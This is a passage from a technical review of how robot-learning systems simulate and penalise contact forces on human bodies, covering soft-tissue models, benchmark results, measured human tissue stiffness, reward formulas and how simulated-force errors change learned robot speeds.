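In a shell model, neighbouring points of the skin are connected, so pressing on one pulls on the others. RCareWorld fills the space around the skeleton with a soft mesh and moves it with Extended Position-Based Dynamics (XPBD), which shifts the mesh's points until they roughly satisfy the constraints between them. Ye and colleagues chose XPBD because finite-element methods were too slow and neural networks would have needed training.

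Adding the soft tissue cut the simulation speed from 507 to 87 frames per second for one person in an empty scene. That is fast enough to run in real time, but if simulating the person takes up most of the computing time, a one-day training run would take nearly six days. Users also have to choose between muscles and soft tissue, because RCareWorld offers them as separate body models.

Ye and colleagues trained a robot arm in this simulator to wipe a patient's upper arm with a sponge, using a reward that subtracts both the distance to the elbow and the force on the gripper. The baseline policy succeeded in 99% of simulated trials. They then retrained it for a real volunteer who found forces up to 20 N comfortable. The robot reached the volunteer's elbow within that range in four of five trials, not counting any camera system failures.

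This is encouraging, but five trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 38% to 96%. Ye and colleagues plot the simulated and real forces together but do not quantify the error between them. The result therefore shows that a policy can stay gentle after moving to the real world, but not how accurate the simulated force was. The soft sponge and slow wipe also made the test easier.

### The assistive-bathing benchmark

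In a benchmark published in September 2026, He and colleagues went further and fitted the simulated body to measured forces. The benchmark tests robots that touch, push and scrub a simulated person lying on a nursing bed. The person has a rigid skeleton with passive joints, and soft shells over regions such as the forearm, upper arm and abdomen. The fingers and head may stay rigid, so the benchmark doesn't help model the hand in the reference impact.

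Three equations connect the shells to the skeleton. The first moves the bones:

$$M\,\ddot q + h = \sum_{r} J_{c,r}^\top f_c^{(r)} + \tau .$$

Here $q$ contains the joint angles and other coordinates of the skeleton. On the left, $M$ is its inertia, and $h$ combines gravity with velocity-dependent effects. On the right are the joint torques $\tau$ and, for each body region $r$, the force $f_c^{(r)}$ that the shell passes to the bone. The Jacobian $J_{c,r}$ converts that force into its effect on the joints. The second equation moves the shell:

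$$M_f\,\ddot x + f_{\text{int}}(x,\dot x) = f_{\text{ext}} - S^\top f_c .$$

The positions of the shell's points are $x$, the shell's resistance to deformation is $f_{\text{int}}$, and the push from the robot is $f_{\text{ext}}$. The matrix $S$ picks out the anchors, which are the points where the shell attaches to the bone. The third equation gives the force at those anchors:

$$f_c = K_c\,\phi + D_c\,\dot\phi ,$$

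where $\phi$ is the distance between each anchor on the shell and its target on the bone.

When a robot presses on the forearm, the shell dents and shifts, which stretches the anchors. The anchors hold the shell back and push on the bone with equal force, and the arm swings if its joints allow it. In a steady press, the anchors carry the whole contact force apart from the shell's weight, so the stiffness $K_c$ determines how far the shell shifts but has little effect on the force. In a quick blow, $K_c$ and $D_c$ also affect the peak force.

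To calibrate the model, He and colleagues had a Franka Panda arm push on a medical-care manikin with a soft surface and movable joints. They recorded force against indentation on the forearm and abdomen, repeated the same pushes in simulation, and adjusted the soft-tissue parameters until the curves agreed. They plot the curves together to show the agreement but report no numerical error.

The benchmark's force limits are based on the pain-onset values that Behrens et al. measured for pinching: 100 N for the forearm and upper-arm muscles and 60 N for the abdomen. He et al. multiply these values by 0.35, which gives limits of 35 N for both arm regions and 21 N for the abdomen. A run passes only if its peak force stays within the limit for that region.

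The tests compared three ways of controlling the robot on seven tasks, with 20 starting positions per task, or 140 runs per method. State Machine uses a language model to choose among scripted motions that the software fits to an initial camera image. VoxPoser uses language and vision models to map where the gripper should go. π0.5 is a general robot-control network that received no extra training for bathing. None of the three methods received the simulated forces as input.

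| Method | Task success | Success in the correct region | Also within the force gate | Median peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Machine | 72.9% | 72.9% | 56.4% | 19.5 N |
| VoxPoser | 27.9% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 1.5 N |
| π0.5 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.4 N |

State Machine's successes fall from 102 to 79 only because of the force check, since all 102 runs touched the correct region. Any benchmark that ignores force would count the 23 rejected runs as successes. Another 13 runs exceeded the force limit but had already failed for other reasons.

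VoxPoser's results show the opposite danger, because a force cost on its own would favour it even though it often failed the task. The force check never disqualified any of its successes, but mostly because it hardly pressed at all. On the forearm, it reached the right place in 57 of 60 runs, as often as State Machine, but completed the task in only 20, compared with State Machine's 54. The forces for π0.5 all come from contacts with the wrong part of the body.

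### How the gate changes the result

He and colleagues describe the factor of 0.35 as a representative choice, and recompute the results for factors from 0.20 to 1.00. This sweep also shows how far an error in simulated force would change the score. With a factor $\gamma$, a run passes when

$$F_{\text{peak}} \le \gamma\,F_{\text{pain}} .$$

If the simulator multiplied every force by $s$, the same run would pass when $s F_{\text{peak}} \le \gamma F_{\text{pain}}$, or

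$$F_{\text{peak}} \le \frac{\gamma}{s}\,F_{\text{pain}} .$$

For fixed trajectories, overstating every force 1.75-fold is therefore the same as tightening the factor from 0.35 to 0.20.

| Factor | Gates (arm, abdomen) | State Machine successes within the gate | Same as keeping 0.35 and multiplying every force by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 N, 12 N | 35.0% | 1.75 |
| 0.35 | 35 N, 21 N | 56.4% | 1 |
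| 0.70 | 70 N, 42 N | 71.4% | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 100 N, 60 N | 72.1% | 0.35 |

So for the same robot motions, a simulator that halved every force would give 71.4%, and one that overstated every force by 75% would give 35.0%. The contact laws compared earlier differ by more than that in a light impact. The ranking of the methods is more robust, because VoxPoser stays at 27.9% and π0.5 at 0% throughout. At a factor of 1.00, only one successful State Machine run exceeds the pain-onset value itself.

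The equivalence has limits because a real simulator error wouldn't multiply every force by the same number, and a stiffer or softer body would also change how the robot and the person move. State Machine doesn't correct its plan after the first image, so its commanded motion would stay the same, though the actual motion after contact might change.

The calibration has gaps too. A manikin's surface may be much stiffer or softer than human tissue. The simulated upper arm reuses the forearm's parameters, although 40 of the 140 runs per method take place on the upper arm. He and colleagues measured no unloading, so the data don't show how much energy the body absorbs or how it recovers. They also haven't systematically studied how the results depend on $K_c$ and $D_c$.

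The most important gap for force costs is that nobody trained a policy on the calibrated force. The benchmark scores existing methods, which don't use that force. A policy trained on it could learn motions that seem gentle only because the model underestimates their force, and the benchmark can't show whether this happens.

### Finite-element tissue

Finite-element models can show how a load spreads beneath the skin, which matters because deep tissue can suffer damage that surface pressure doesn't reveal.

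Doherty, Landis and colleagues (2022), in *Template models for simulation of surface manipulation of musculoskeletal extremities*, built eight such models from the arms and legs of two body donors. Each has a rigid bone surrounded by a single material that stands for skin, fat and muscle together. They fitted the material's stiffness to measurements from an ultrasound probe pressed into the limb. Before fitting, when the model used a published value, the female donor's simulated upper arm had a stiffness of 3.08 N/mm, twice the measured 1.53 N/mm. The published value made seven of the eight simulated limbs too stiff.

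These models are too slow for ordinary training. On a single processor, simulating one 15 mm press into the thigh took six hours with a mesh fine enough to give a stable result. At that rate, ten thousand presses would take nearly seven years. The coarsest mesh took 76 minutes but gave a force 18% higher than the finest mesh did. Doherty and colleagues point out that fitting a coarse model to measurements can compensate for this extra stiffness. Such fitting is probably the most practical use of these measurements in robot learning.

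Their fits also show why it is risky to copy an elastic modulus from one body to another. The male donor's forearm had 4.5 times the modulus of the female donor's, but its tissue was also 4.4 times thicker. By the elastic-foundation formula, these differences almost cancel, so both forearms have about the same stiffness per unit area. An engineer who combined one donor's modulus with the other's tissue thickness would get a skin surface more than four times too stiff or too soft.

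Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Surface Indentation Assessment*, modelled one man's hand and forearm with 179 parts, including 30 muscles and 49 ligaments. They collected three published material laws each for skin, fat and muscle, and compared the forces simulated with different combinations to those measured in slow presses on the same man. At a site with thick muscle, the measured force was 1.43 N, while the simulated force ranged from 0.24 to 10.03 N depending on the combination.

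A combination that fit one site well did not always fit another. The best combination for a site with thick fat explained 97% of the variation in force there, but only 34% at the muscle site. A combination chosen for its results at two sites did better at the third, explaining 88% of the variation, with a peak force 19% off. Anatomically detailed models therefore still need measurements from the body region that the robot will touch.

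Neither finite-element study covers an impact. Chen and colleagues pressed at 0.5 mm/s, a thousand times slower than the reference impact, and left out muscle contraction and tissue's greater resistance to faster loading. Doherty and colleagues also pressed slowly and left out the effects of speed.

### Measured human stiffness

Broader data do exist. Neumann, Owings and colleagues (2018), in *Reference data on thickness and mechanics of tissue layers and anthropometry*, pressed an ultrasound probe into the arms and legs of 50 men and 50 women. They published the forces and the thickness of skin, fat and muscle at eight sites. A follow-up by Neumann, Doherty and colleagues (2023), in *Role of multi-layer tissue composition of musculoskeletal extremities*, treats fat and muscle as two springs in a row:

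$$\frac{A}{k} = \frac{t_m}{E_m} + \frac{t_f}{E_f} .$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness over a contact area $A$, and $t$ and $E$ are the thickness and modulus of muscle and fat. For the front of the upper arm, with 25 mm of muscle and 5 mm of fat, the formula gives a stiffness of about 0.7 N/mm over 4 cm². Another 10 mm of fat lowers this to about 0.5 N/mm.

The best version of this model predicted the measured softness with an average error of 25%. Peak force scales with the square root of stiffness, so a 25% error in stiffness changes peak force by only about 12%, which is small compared with the errors from contact solvers. Applying the model to a new person requires only an ultrasound image.

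A bigger problem is that these stiffness values come from gentle presses. At the three sites that Chen and colleagues tested, the forces and depths imply a stiffness of 0.4 to 0.6 N/mm, less than a hundredth of the 75 N/mm that TS 15066 assigns to the hand. Part of the gap probably arises because tissue becomes much stiffer as it is squeezed against bone. At the thumb pad's 0.4 N/mm, the reference impact would peak at only 7 N, but it would compress the tissue by almost 19 mm, which is more than the thickness of a thumb pad. A stiffness from gentle presses is therefore unsafe to use in an impact simulation, and 75 N/mm is probably far too stiff for simulating a light wipe.

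A person's posture can affect contact force more than their build. Neumann and colleagues cite a study in which the stiffness of lower-leg tissue changed by 460% when people changed posture, while its thickness changed by only 10%. Tensed muscle is a likely reason. By the spring formula, a stiffness increase of that size would more than double the peak force, and a model fitted to relaxed limbs would not capture this effect.

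Differences between people also affect the limit that the simulated force is compared with. *The influence of contact body size*, a study of pain for the design of a collision dummy, cites evidence that people with obesity have a significantly lower pressure pain threshold. A thicker layer of fat lowers the simulated peak force, so with a fixed limit, the force cost could rate a contact as safer for someone who may feel pain at a lower pressure.

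## Force costs in published robot-learning systems

Researchers have so far used the soft, calibrated body in the bathing benchmark by He and colleagues only to evaluate policies. The robots that learned from a force cost trained against simpler models: a rigid plate, a jointed dummy, or virtual springs with no body. In two dressing projects, researchers considered simulated force too inaccurate and used forces measured on real people for learning instead. Several teams also measured forces on a real robot after training, and these measurements are the best evidence so far on whether this kind of training makes contact gentler.

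### The simulated person

Mulkana and colleagues used a flat plate as the hand because modeling a whole body would slow down training. They say a plate can closely mimic a real hand if its friction and mass are right.

Mass does matter, but this claim leaves out stiffness and the time step, which matter at least as much. Suppose a gripper with an effective mass of 0.93 kg, the paper's figure for its robot, hits the free 0.5 kg plate at 0.8 m/s. With rigid contact, the simulator would report 16 N at the paper's 60 steps per second and 261 N at 1,000, with the same mass and friction. The spring formula gives 125 N for a hand stiffness of 75 N/mm.

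By the same calculation, the gripper would have to hit the free plate at about 2.6 m/s for the simulator to report 50 N. Yet the policy rewarded only for reaching exceeded 50 N in 52% of attempts. Perhaps it moved very fast, the plate could not recoil freely, or the motors kept pushing after contact. The simulated arm's effective mass at contact may also exceed 0.93 kg.

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) also uses PyBullet, for tasks such as scratching an itch, bathing and dressing. Its simulated person has rigid limbs and 40 joints, and can have a tremor, weak muscles or a limited range of motion. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, builds its collision shapes from simple geometric forms. It rewards contact forces between 1.5 and 3.5 N, so a solver error of a few newtons could put a good touch outside that range.

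Humanoid robots need a simulated partner that moves. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* gives this partner a physical body whose joints follow a reference motion through spring-like controllers, so it can yield when the robot pushes. *Rhythm* (2026), which trains two humanoids to interact with each other, penalizes forces outside a set range. The upper limit is meant to prevent "explosive collisions", which could mean either solver artifacts or hard blows.

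In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) used no simulated partner when training a Unitree G1 humanoid to hug people and help them stand up. These tasks can involve contact at the hand, elbow and shoulder at the same time. The researchers considered contact forces from engines such as MuJoCo and IsaacGym unsuitable because they are often noisy and local, and aren't coordinated along the arm. These forces also arise only when the robot happens to collide with something during training, so the policy is trained on few kinds of contact.

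They replaced the engine's forces with springs attached to the shoulders, elbows and hands:

$$f = K\,(x_{\text{anchor}} - x) .$$

Here $x$ is the position of the link and $K$ is the stiffness of the spring. To imitate the robot pressing against someone, the software keeps the anchor where the contact began. To imitate someone pulling or pushing the robot's arm, it takes the anchor from a posture in a library of recorded human motion. Using whole postures keeps the forces on the hand, elbow and shoulder consistent with each other. Every five seconds, the software chooses new anchors and a new set of links to push. It applies no force 40% of the time. The forces range from 0 to about 25 N.

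Computing the interaction force from a spring formula instead of a collision removes solver artifacts from it. It also removes impacts, so training never includes a blow that peaks within a few milliseconds. The stiffness ranges from 5 to 250, presumably in N/m, since those units fit the reported forces. If so, even the stiffest spring is 300 times softer than the 75 N/mm in TS 15066, and 10 N stretches it by 4 cm. Such a spring can represent a person's arm or torso giving way, but not skin and muscle pressed against bone. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the springs omit friction and the viscoelasticity of human tissue.

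In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy rolls a person over by choosing two places on the body and the force to apply at each, up to 200 N vertically and 300 N horizontally. The size of the force therefore doesn't depend on a contact solver, but the 300 N limit is more than twice the 140 N that TS 15066 allows for a sustained press on the chest.

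The dressing projects faced a harder simulation problem, because a sleeve stretches, slides and catches as the robot pulls it along an arm. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a force threshold of 40 units in simulation and warn that these units do not correspond to newtons. Their simulated garments were also often stretchier and more slippery than real ones, so they usually did not get caught on the person, whereas real garments often did. Even if the simulator computed force accurately, a policy could not learn to avoid snags that rarely occurred in training.

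### What the penalty charges for

Mulkana and colleagues set the reward for touching the hand at 50 minus the contact force in newtons, and give no reward without contact. Each additional newton lowers the reward by 1, whether the force is below or above the 50 N threshold. The threshold only determines which attempts count as violations and how large a bonus the policy receives for touching the hand at all. Raising it to 280 N would increase the reward for any contact but leave the difference in reward between hard and soft contact unchanged.

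In the final version, that bonus gives nearly 100 points per step for a very light touch, so if touching the hand doesn't end the attempt, the robot could earn more by resting on it for a while than by reaching the object, which earns 500 points. The reported completion times of about half a second suggest that the policy didn't learn to do this.

The version that cut violations from 13% to 0.2% added terms for smooth, well-paced motion and doubled the force weight, so the motion terms may not account for the whole reduction. Doubling the force weight without the motion terms made the robot overly cautious. The 0.2% figure is based on very few events, since Mulkana and colleagues count one violation in 1,000 simulated attempts.

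They also compared their policy with two constrained methods.

| Method | Task success | Violations | Force on the hand, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their reward | 87% | 1 | 9.9 ± 14.7 N |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 56% | 1 | 14.8 ± 29.6 N |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33% | 7 | 6.1 ± 44.0 N |

The policy trained with their reward had no fewer violations than SAC-Lagrangian, but it completed the task far more often. Constrained Policy Optimization had the lowest mean force and the widest spread, which suggests many soft touches and a few very hard blows. Its constraint on the expected total cost allows this pattern.

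Lu and colleagues rely less on a penalty. During training, a simple model calculates how a compliant arm would move. In this model, a driving force pulls each link toward its intended position but cannot exceed a threshold between 5 and 15 N, and the policy earns rewards for matching the model's motion and forces. The threshold changes every five seconds and the policy receives it as an input, so a user can later set the limit for a particular task. A separate penalty applies when

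$$\|f\| > \tau_{\text{safe}} + 10 \text{ N} ,$$

where $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ is the current threshold. The extra 10 N keeps the policy from becoming too timid, but it is large compared with the thresholds. With a threshold of 10 N, the penalty starts above 20 N. With a threshold of 15 N, it starts above 25 N, about where the sampled forces end, so it can hardly ever apply. The capped driving force probably does most of the work.

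Lu and colleagues' thresholds have a better basis in comfort than most. A force of 5 to 15 N over the 16 cm² of a typical hugging contact gives a pressure of 3 to 9 kPa (0.3 to 0.9 N/cm²). They cite measurements of children's hugs in which a soft hug was below 7 kPa and a strong one was about 18 kPa.

Erickson and colleagues combine seven costs that represent a person's preferences. Four of them concern force: contact away from the target, force above 10 N near the target, pressure from large tools, and force from clothing. The cost for force above 10 N has a weight of 0.05 and the other three have weights of 0.01, while spilling food or water on the person has a weight of 1. The costs have different units, so their weights aren't directly comparable. But if the cost of contact away from the target is simply the force in newtons, 50 N of such contact subtracts only 0.5 from the reward at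 each step.

The separate pressure cost exists because a robot sometimes has to use a large force over a wide area, for example to lift an arm back onto a bed. The trained policies often lifted the arm with the thin edge of the tool. The cost correctly penalized this contact heavily, but the policies didn't learn a better way to lift, and the best robot succeeded in 8% of attempts.

Similar costs are used to train robots to assemble parts, with no person involved. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) used the excess form to train a robot to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts. The threshold varied between 5 and 10 N during training, and the policy received it as an input. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in MuJoCo to push a block across a table. They reduced the force reading to a yes-or-no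 signal with a 50 N threshold because force sensors are difficult to calibrate.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, applied their penalty to measured forces instead of simulated ones:

$$r = -\min\left(1,\; \frac{\|f\|}{8}\right)^2 .$$

The 8 N is the level that 95% of the forces in their data did not exceed. Above it, the penalty stops growing.

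The next table shows each formula's weighted contribution to the reward in one time step. It uses a 10 N threshold for Lu and colleagues, and a 7.5 N threshold with the peg-insertion weight for Noseworthy and colleagues.

| System | 6 N | 15 N | 30 N | 100 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulkana and colleagues | +88 | +70 | +40 | −100 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Noseworthy and colleagues | 0 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18.5 |
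| Lin and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Hao and colleagues | −0.06 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Penalty sizes can't be compared between rows because each system has different task rewards. Within a row, they show which contacts the training discourages. Two of the five formulas give 30 N and 100 N the same penalty. Hao and colleagues handle dangerous forces with a separate rule that ends a dressing trial when the force exceeds 18 N.

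### Handovers with an energy shield

Mulkana and colleagues found in simulation that their policy could not guarantee safety once its actions varied randomly. For the trials with people, they added a shield that slows the gripper whenever its kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 J. For the 0.93 kg mass they use, this limits the speed to about 0.80 m/s. They argue that the shield also keeps the contact force below 50 N, because force is the rate at which momentum changes.

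The argument is incomplete, because the limit restricts how much momentum the gripper has but not how quickly the hand stops it. For the 0.5 kg hand and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the spring formula gives

$$F = 0.80 \times \sqrt{0.325 \times 75\,000} \approx 125 \text{ N} .$$

If the hand is clamped, the force is 212 N. Both this and the free-hand force are below the transient limit of 280 N in TS 15066, but well above 50 N. The free-hand force would stay below 50 N only if the stiffness were less than about 12 N/mm. The soft part of a palm may be that compliant at first touch, but it stiffens as the gripper presses it toward the bone.

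The effective mass of 0.93 kg also looks low for an arm carrying a gripper. Kirschner and colleagues list 2.9 kg for the Franka arm, a different model, using the pose-dependent formula. At the same speed, a mass of 2.9 kg raises the estimated force to 144 N for the free hand and 375 N for the clamped one.

The measured forces were far lower. Twelve participants each held out five objects in two positions, and the robot picked up each object three times in each position, for 360 trials. The peak force stayed below 10 N in all trials, below 7 N in 95%, and below 3 N in most.

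These results are consistent with the 125 N estimate, which applies to a blow at the speed limit. By the same formula, a 10 N contact corresponds to about 0.06 m/s, far too slow for the shield to intervene. The robot probably approached slowly, since training rewarded smaller steps near the hand. The participants also had instructions to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. In a separate test, half of the robot's reaches ended more than 1 cm from the target.

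The trials therefore show that the whole arrangement was gentle under these conditions, but they don't test the shield at its limit. Mulkana and colleagues also report no real trials with the reach-only policy, so the effect of the force term can't be separated from the effects of the shield and the participants' caution.

A sensor in the robot's wrist measured force 250 times per second. A blow of 125 N would last about 6.5 milliseconds, long enough for at least one reading of 72 N or more. Sampling alone could not reduce the reading to 10 N, although any smoothing inside the sensor would lower it further.

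The sensor's position is a bigger limitation. The gripper sits between the sensor and the person's hand, so the sensor measures only the part of an impact that slows the arm behind it. With 0.9 kg in front of the sensor and an effective mass of 2 kg behind it, an uncorrected reading would be about 69% of the force on the hand. If the gripper's fingers pinch a fold of skin as they close on a screw, the opposing forces on the two fingers cancel, so the wrist sensor doesn't measure the pinch.

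A wrist sensor can't measure pressure. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest median forces, and a screw can concentrate its load on a small spot. If 7 N passed through a tip 2 mm across, the pressure would be about 220 N/cm². The TS 15066 limits for different parts of the hand range from 190 to 300 N/cm², so this pressure would exceed the lowest of them. The statistical comparison of the objects seems to leave out four of the twelve participants, because its degrees of freedom correspond to eight.

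### Measured forces on other robots

Lu and colleagues tested their humanoid by pushing its wrist away from a fixed pose with a handheld force gauge. Moving the wrist took up to 24.6 N with a policy trained without outside forces, and 51.1 N with one trained to withstand strong forces at the hands. Their new policy, with a force limit of 10 N, gave way at about that force in different arm positions, within a range of 5 to 15 N.

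The robot also hugged a mannequin wearing pressure-sensing pads, both well aligned and deliberately out of position. The new policy kept the forces bounded and steady in both cases, while the other two produced higher or less predictable forces or failed to sustain the hug. In real-world experiments, the force occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N, which is small in absolute terms but up to 60% of a 5 N limit.

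The limit the policy learned with virtual springs therefore carried over fairly well to a real robot. But the tests used slow pushes and sustained hugs, which resemble the training. The gauge measures how easily a person can move the robot's arm, not how hard the arm would hit someone it swung into. The pads have 40 sensors, and Lu and colleagues assume that each covers 6 by 6 mm. The sensors therefore cover about 14 cm² in total, and the pads could miss pressure between them. The robot also hugged people of different builds, but the paper reports no forces for those hugs.

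The assembly robot provides a cleaner test of a force penalty, because Noseworthy and colleagues trained policies with and without the penalty and ran both kinds on the real arm. The table compares them at the same controller stiffness, with 45 trials per entry.

| Task and training | Success | Mean force | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, with penalty | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| Peg, without penalty | 71% | 10.7 N | 16.6 N |
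| Gear, with penalty | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Gear, without penalty | 73% | 9.5 N | 15.7 N |

The penalty raised the success rate and nearly halved the mean force for the peg. Peak force fell less, by 23% for the peg and only 4% for the gear. Even with the penalty, the average peak was above 10 N, the highest threshold used in training. One likely reason is that the penalty sums the excess force over time, so a brief peak adds little to it, although the peak can be the most important part of a contact with a human hand.

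Using a less stiff controller without the penalty lowered the peak forces more than the penalty did, to 11.9 N for the peg and 11.0 N for the gear, but both success rates were lower than with the penalty. An engineer who cares mainly about the initial impact might therefore start with the controller.

The policy responded to its force threshold. Noseworthy and colleagues tested it on a buckle that takes 15 N to close, starting with a threshold of 7.5 N and raising it by 5 N after each failure. In nine of ten runs, the buckle closed only on the third attempt, when the threshold had reached 17.5 N.

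### Learning force from real people

Sun and colleagues trained their dressing policy in simulation using only camera-like input. They then recorded 264 dressing trials with 11 people and trained a neural network to predict the force a movement would produce. The network receives the current view of the garment and arm, the last five force readings and the proposed movement. During dressing, the robot considers many possible movements, rejects those with a predicted force above 5.4 N, and takes the remaining one that the dressing policy rates most likely. In about 4% of steps, every predicted force was above the threshold, and the robot took the movement with the lowest.

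A test of 240 trials with ten new people compared the system with two versions that lacked the force filter. The measured force exceeded 5.4 N by an average of 0.089 N with the filter, and by 0.34 and 0.39 N in the two versions without it. The sleeve also covered more of the arm with the filter, 81% compared with 71%. Safety and performance improved together because a rising force often means that the garment has caught, so avoiding the force also avoids the snag.

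An average excess can hide short peaks. If the force stayed below the threshold in 99 steps and reached 14.3 N in the hundredth, the average excess would also be 0.089 N. A rule that stopped any trial above 15 N limited how high such peaks could go.

The participants kept their arms still. Hao and colleagues later asked people to wave, scratch their heads or use a phone while the robot dressed them. In PyBullet comparisons with a moving arm, the force filter hardly helped, probably because it cannot predict where the arm will go next. The sleeve covered 37% of the upper arm with the filter and 36% without it. Hao and colleagues' method covered 64%. It gives the policy the current force as an input and fine-tunes the policy on recorded trials from the environment where it will run.

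For the real robot, those recordings came from 192 trials with eight people. In the study that followed, which had 12 participants, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average, and participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate. Coverage was lowest, at 60%, when people lowered their arms. Some pulled hard on the garment while doing this, and Hao and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too few forces that large.

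Real data will probably always have this gap, because researchers can't ethically record forces that would injure someone. Sun and colleagues chose their data-collection methods partly to avoid exposing participants to high forces. The resulting model can distinguish a comfortable pull from an uncomfortable one but has little basis for predicting a hard blow.

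## How errors in simulated force change the learned policy

The training software computes the cost from simulated force, which is biased. Because training adjusts the policy to lower that cost, the robot moves differently around real people than it would if the simulated force were accurate.

There is good evidence that simulated forces are biased. The reference impact, which the spring formula puts at 100 N, came out anywhere from 15 to 268 N depending on the engine and time step. Training also responds to force costs. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021) penalizes foot forces above a threshold in a legged robot. Policies from an earlier training stage without this penalty hit the ground hard, while the final policy kept the estimated impact forces very low in drop tests. But if no contact in training comes near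 the threshold, the cost is always zero, and an error in the simulated force may not change the policy.

There is less evidence that real behavior shifts as a result. The clearest comes from *TDC*, where Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four robot policies trained to imitate real or simulated demonstrations. ForceVLA and ACP are force-aware, while π0 and E2VLA control only position. The table shows success rates on a real robot without disturbances.

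| Policy | Peg insertion, real → simulated training data | Whiteboard wiping, real → simulated training data |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 30% → 30% | 60% → 60% |
| E2VLA | 35% → 55% | 90% → 55% |
| ForceVLA | 15% → 0% | 100% → 5% |
| ACP | 45% → 5% | 60% → 15% |

Training on simulated data did little harm to the position-only policies on average, but the force-aware policies almost stopped working. The comparison is imperfect because the position-only policies trained in simulation ran with a compliant controller of medium stiffness. The experiment also measured success rather than force, and none of the policies were trained with a force cost. The results therefore show that inaccurate simulated forces can make a policy fail at its task, but not that they make a robot hit people harder.

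### How a stiffness error becomes a speed error

For a policy that gains reward by moving fast, the force limit acts as a speed limit. Setting the peak force in the spring formula equal to the limit gives the highest speed at which an impact costs nothing:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\text{lim}}}{\sqrt{\mu k}} .$$

Suppose the simulated hand has stiffness $ck$ instead of $k$. Every simulated impact force is then wrong by a factor of $\sqrt c$, and the policy can move at

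$$v_{\text{sim}} = \frac{v_{\max}}{\sqrt c}, \qquad\text{which produces a real force of}\qquad \frac{F_{\text{lim}}}{\sqrt c} .$$

The table applies this to the reference hand with a limit of 280 N. The last four rows use the earlier force estimates for specific contact settings.

| Simulated contact | Highest speed without cost | Real peak force at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stiffness | 1.4 m/s | 280 N |
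| Ten times too stiff | 0.44 m/s | 89 N |
| Ten times too soft | 4.4 m/s | 885 N |
| Hard contact, 1 ms steps | 0.52 m/s | 105 N |
| Hard contact, 4 ms steps | 2.1 m/s | 420 N |
| Hard contact, 1/60 s steps | 8.7 m/s | 1,750 N |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5.6 m/s | 1,100 N |

If the simulated hand is too stiff, the robot learns to move more slowly than it needs to, and if it is too soft, the robot learns to move dangerously fast. Force grows only with the square root of stiffness, so stiffness can be 44% too high before the force is 20% too high. Most arms working near people probably can't reach the speeds in the last two rows. In those simulations, the force cost would never apply to a hand that is free to move, and the arm's speed limit would determine how hard it hits.

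These figures apply only if the reward pushes the policy right up to the limit. They also apply only to impacts, since a stiffness error may hardly change the force of a sustained press.

### Which errors a new threshold can fix

If the simulator multiplies every force by the same factor $s$, an engineer can multiply the threshold by $s$ too. With an indicator cost, this removes the error completely. With an excess cost, a factor remains:

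$$\max(0,\; sF - sF_{\text{lim}}) = s\,\max(0,\; F - F_{\text{lim}}) .$$

If the cost is a fixed penalty, the engineer also has to divide its weight by $s$. In constrained training, the algorithm usually finds the weight itself, so the engineer scales the budget instead. When Mulkana and colleagues doubled the force weight in their handover reward, the robot became overly cautious. A simulator that doubled every force, with the threshold doubled to match, would have the same effect.

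When contact is modeled as a linear spring, a stiffness error scales every impact force by the same factor. Adjusting the cost threshold by that factor corrects the error for impacts, but can make the threshold wrong for sustained presses. If the simulated hand is ten times too soft, the corrected threshold for a 280 N impact is 89 N. A sustained press that the simulator correctly computes at 100 N would then exceed this threshold, although the limit for pressing on a hand is 140 N.

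*Towards Transferring Tactile-based Continuous Force Control Policies from Simulation to Robot* (2023) applies a scale factor to simulated grasping forces to model the lower forces of softer objects. This suggests that a single factor would not fit every object.

Errors that depend on the situation are worse, because they change which action looks safest. MuJoCo's default contact force grows with the reduced mass, while the force from the spring formula grows with the square root of the reduced mass. Suppose a policy controls a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg and can either hit a free hand at 1.5 m/s or pin the hand against a table at 0.4 m/s.

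| Contact | Spring formula | MuJoCo, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Free hand at 1.5 m/s | 301 N | 76 N |
| Clamped hand at 0.4 m/s | 245 N | 190 N |

By the spring formula, only the blow to the free hand exceeds 280 N. In MuJoCo, the same blow produces much less force than the clamped contact. No threshold can fix this, because any value low enough to forbid the blow also forbids the clamped contact. A threshold of 70 N would be about right for the free hand, but it would limit clamped contacts to 0.15 m/s when 0.46 m/s would be acceptable.

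Force errors that differ between body regions can change where the policy prefers to touch the person. If the simulated forearm is accurate but the upper arm has a quarter of its real stiffness, an impact on the upper arm registers half its real force. A policy that can choose where to make contact would learn to prefer the upper arm. Speed can also distort how contacts rank by force, because a linear tissue model fitted to slow contacts understates the force of fast ones, which matter most.

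### Spikes, missed peaks and the form of the cost

The effect of a single bad reading depends on the form of the cost. The table compares the indicator and excess forms with a peak cost, which counts only the largest excess in an attempt. All three use a threshold of 280 N, and the false spike is the 720 N contact artifact estimated earlier for a gripper that never touches the hand.

| Contact during one attempt | Indicator | Excess | Peak |
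|---|---|---|---|
| Blow of 400 N, one reading | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Press of 300 N, ten readings | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| False spike of 720 N, one reading | 1 | 440 | 440 |

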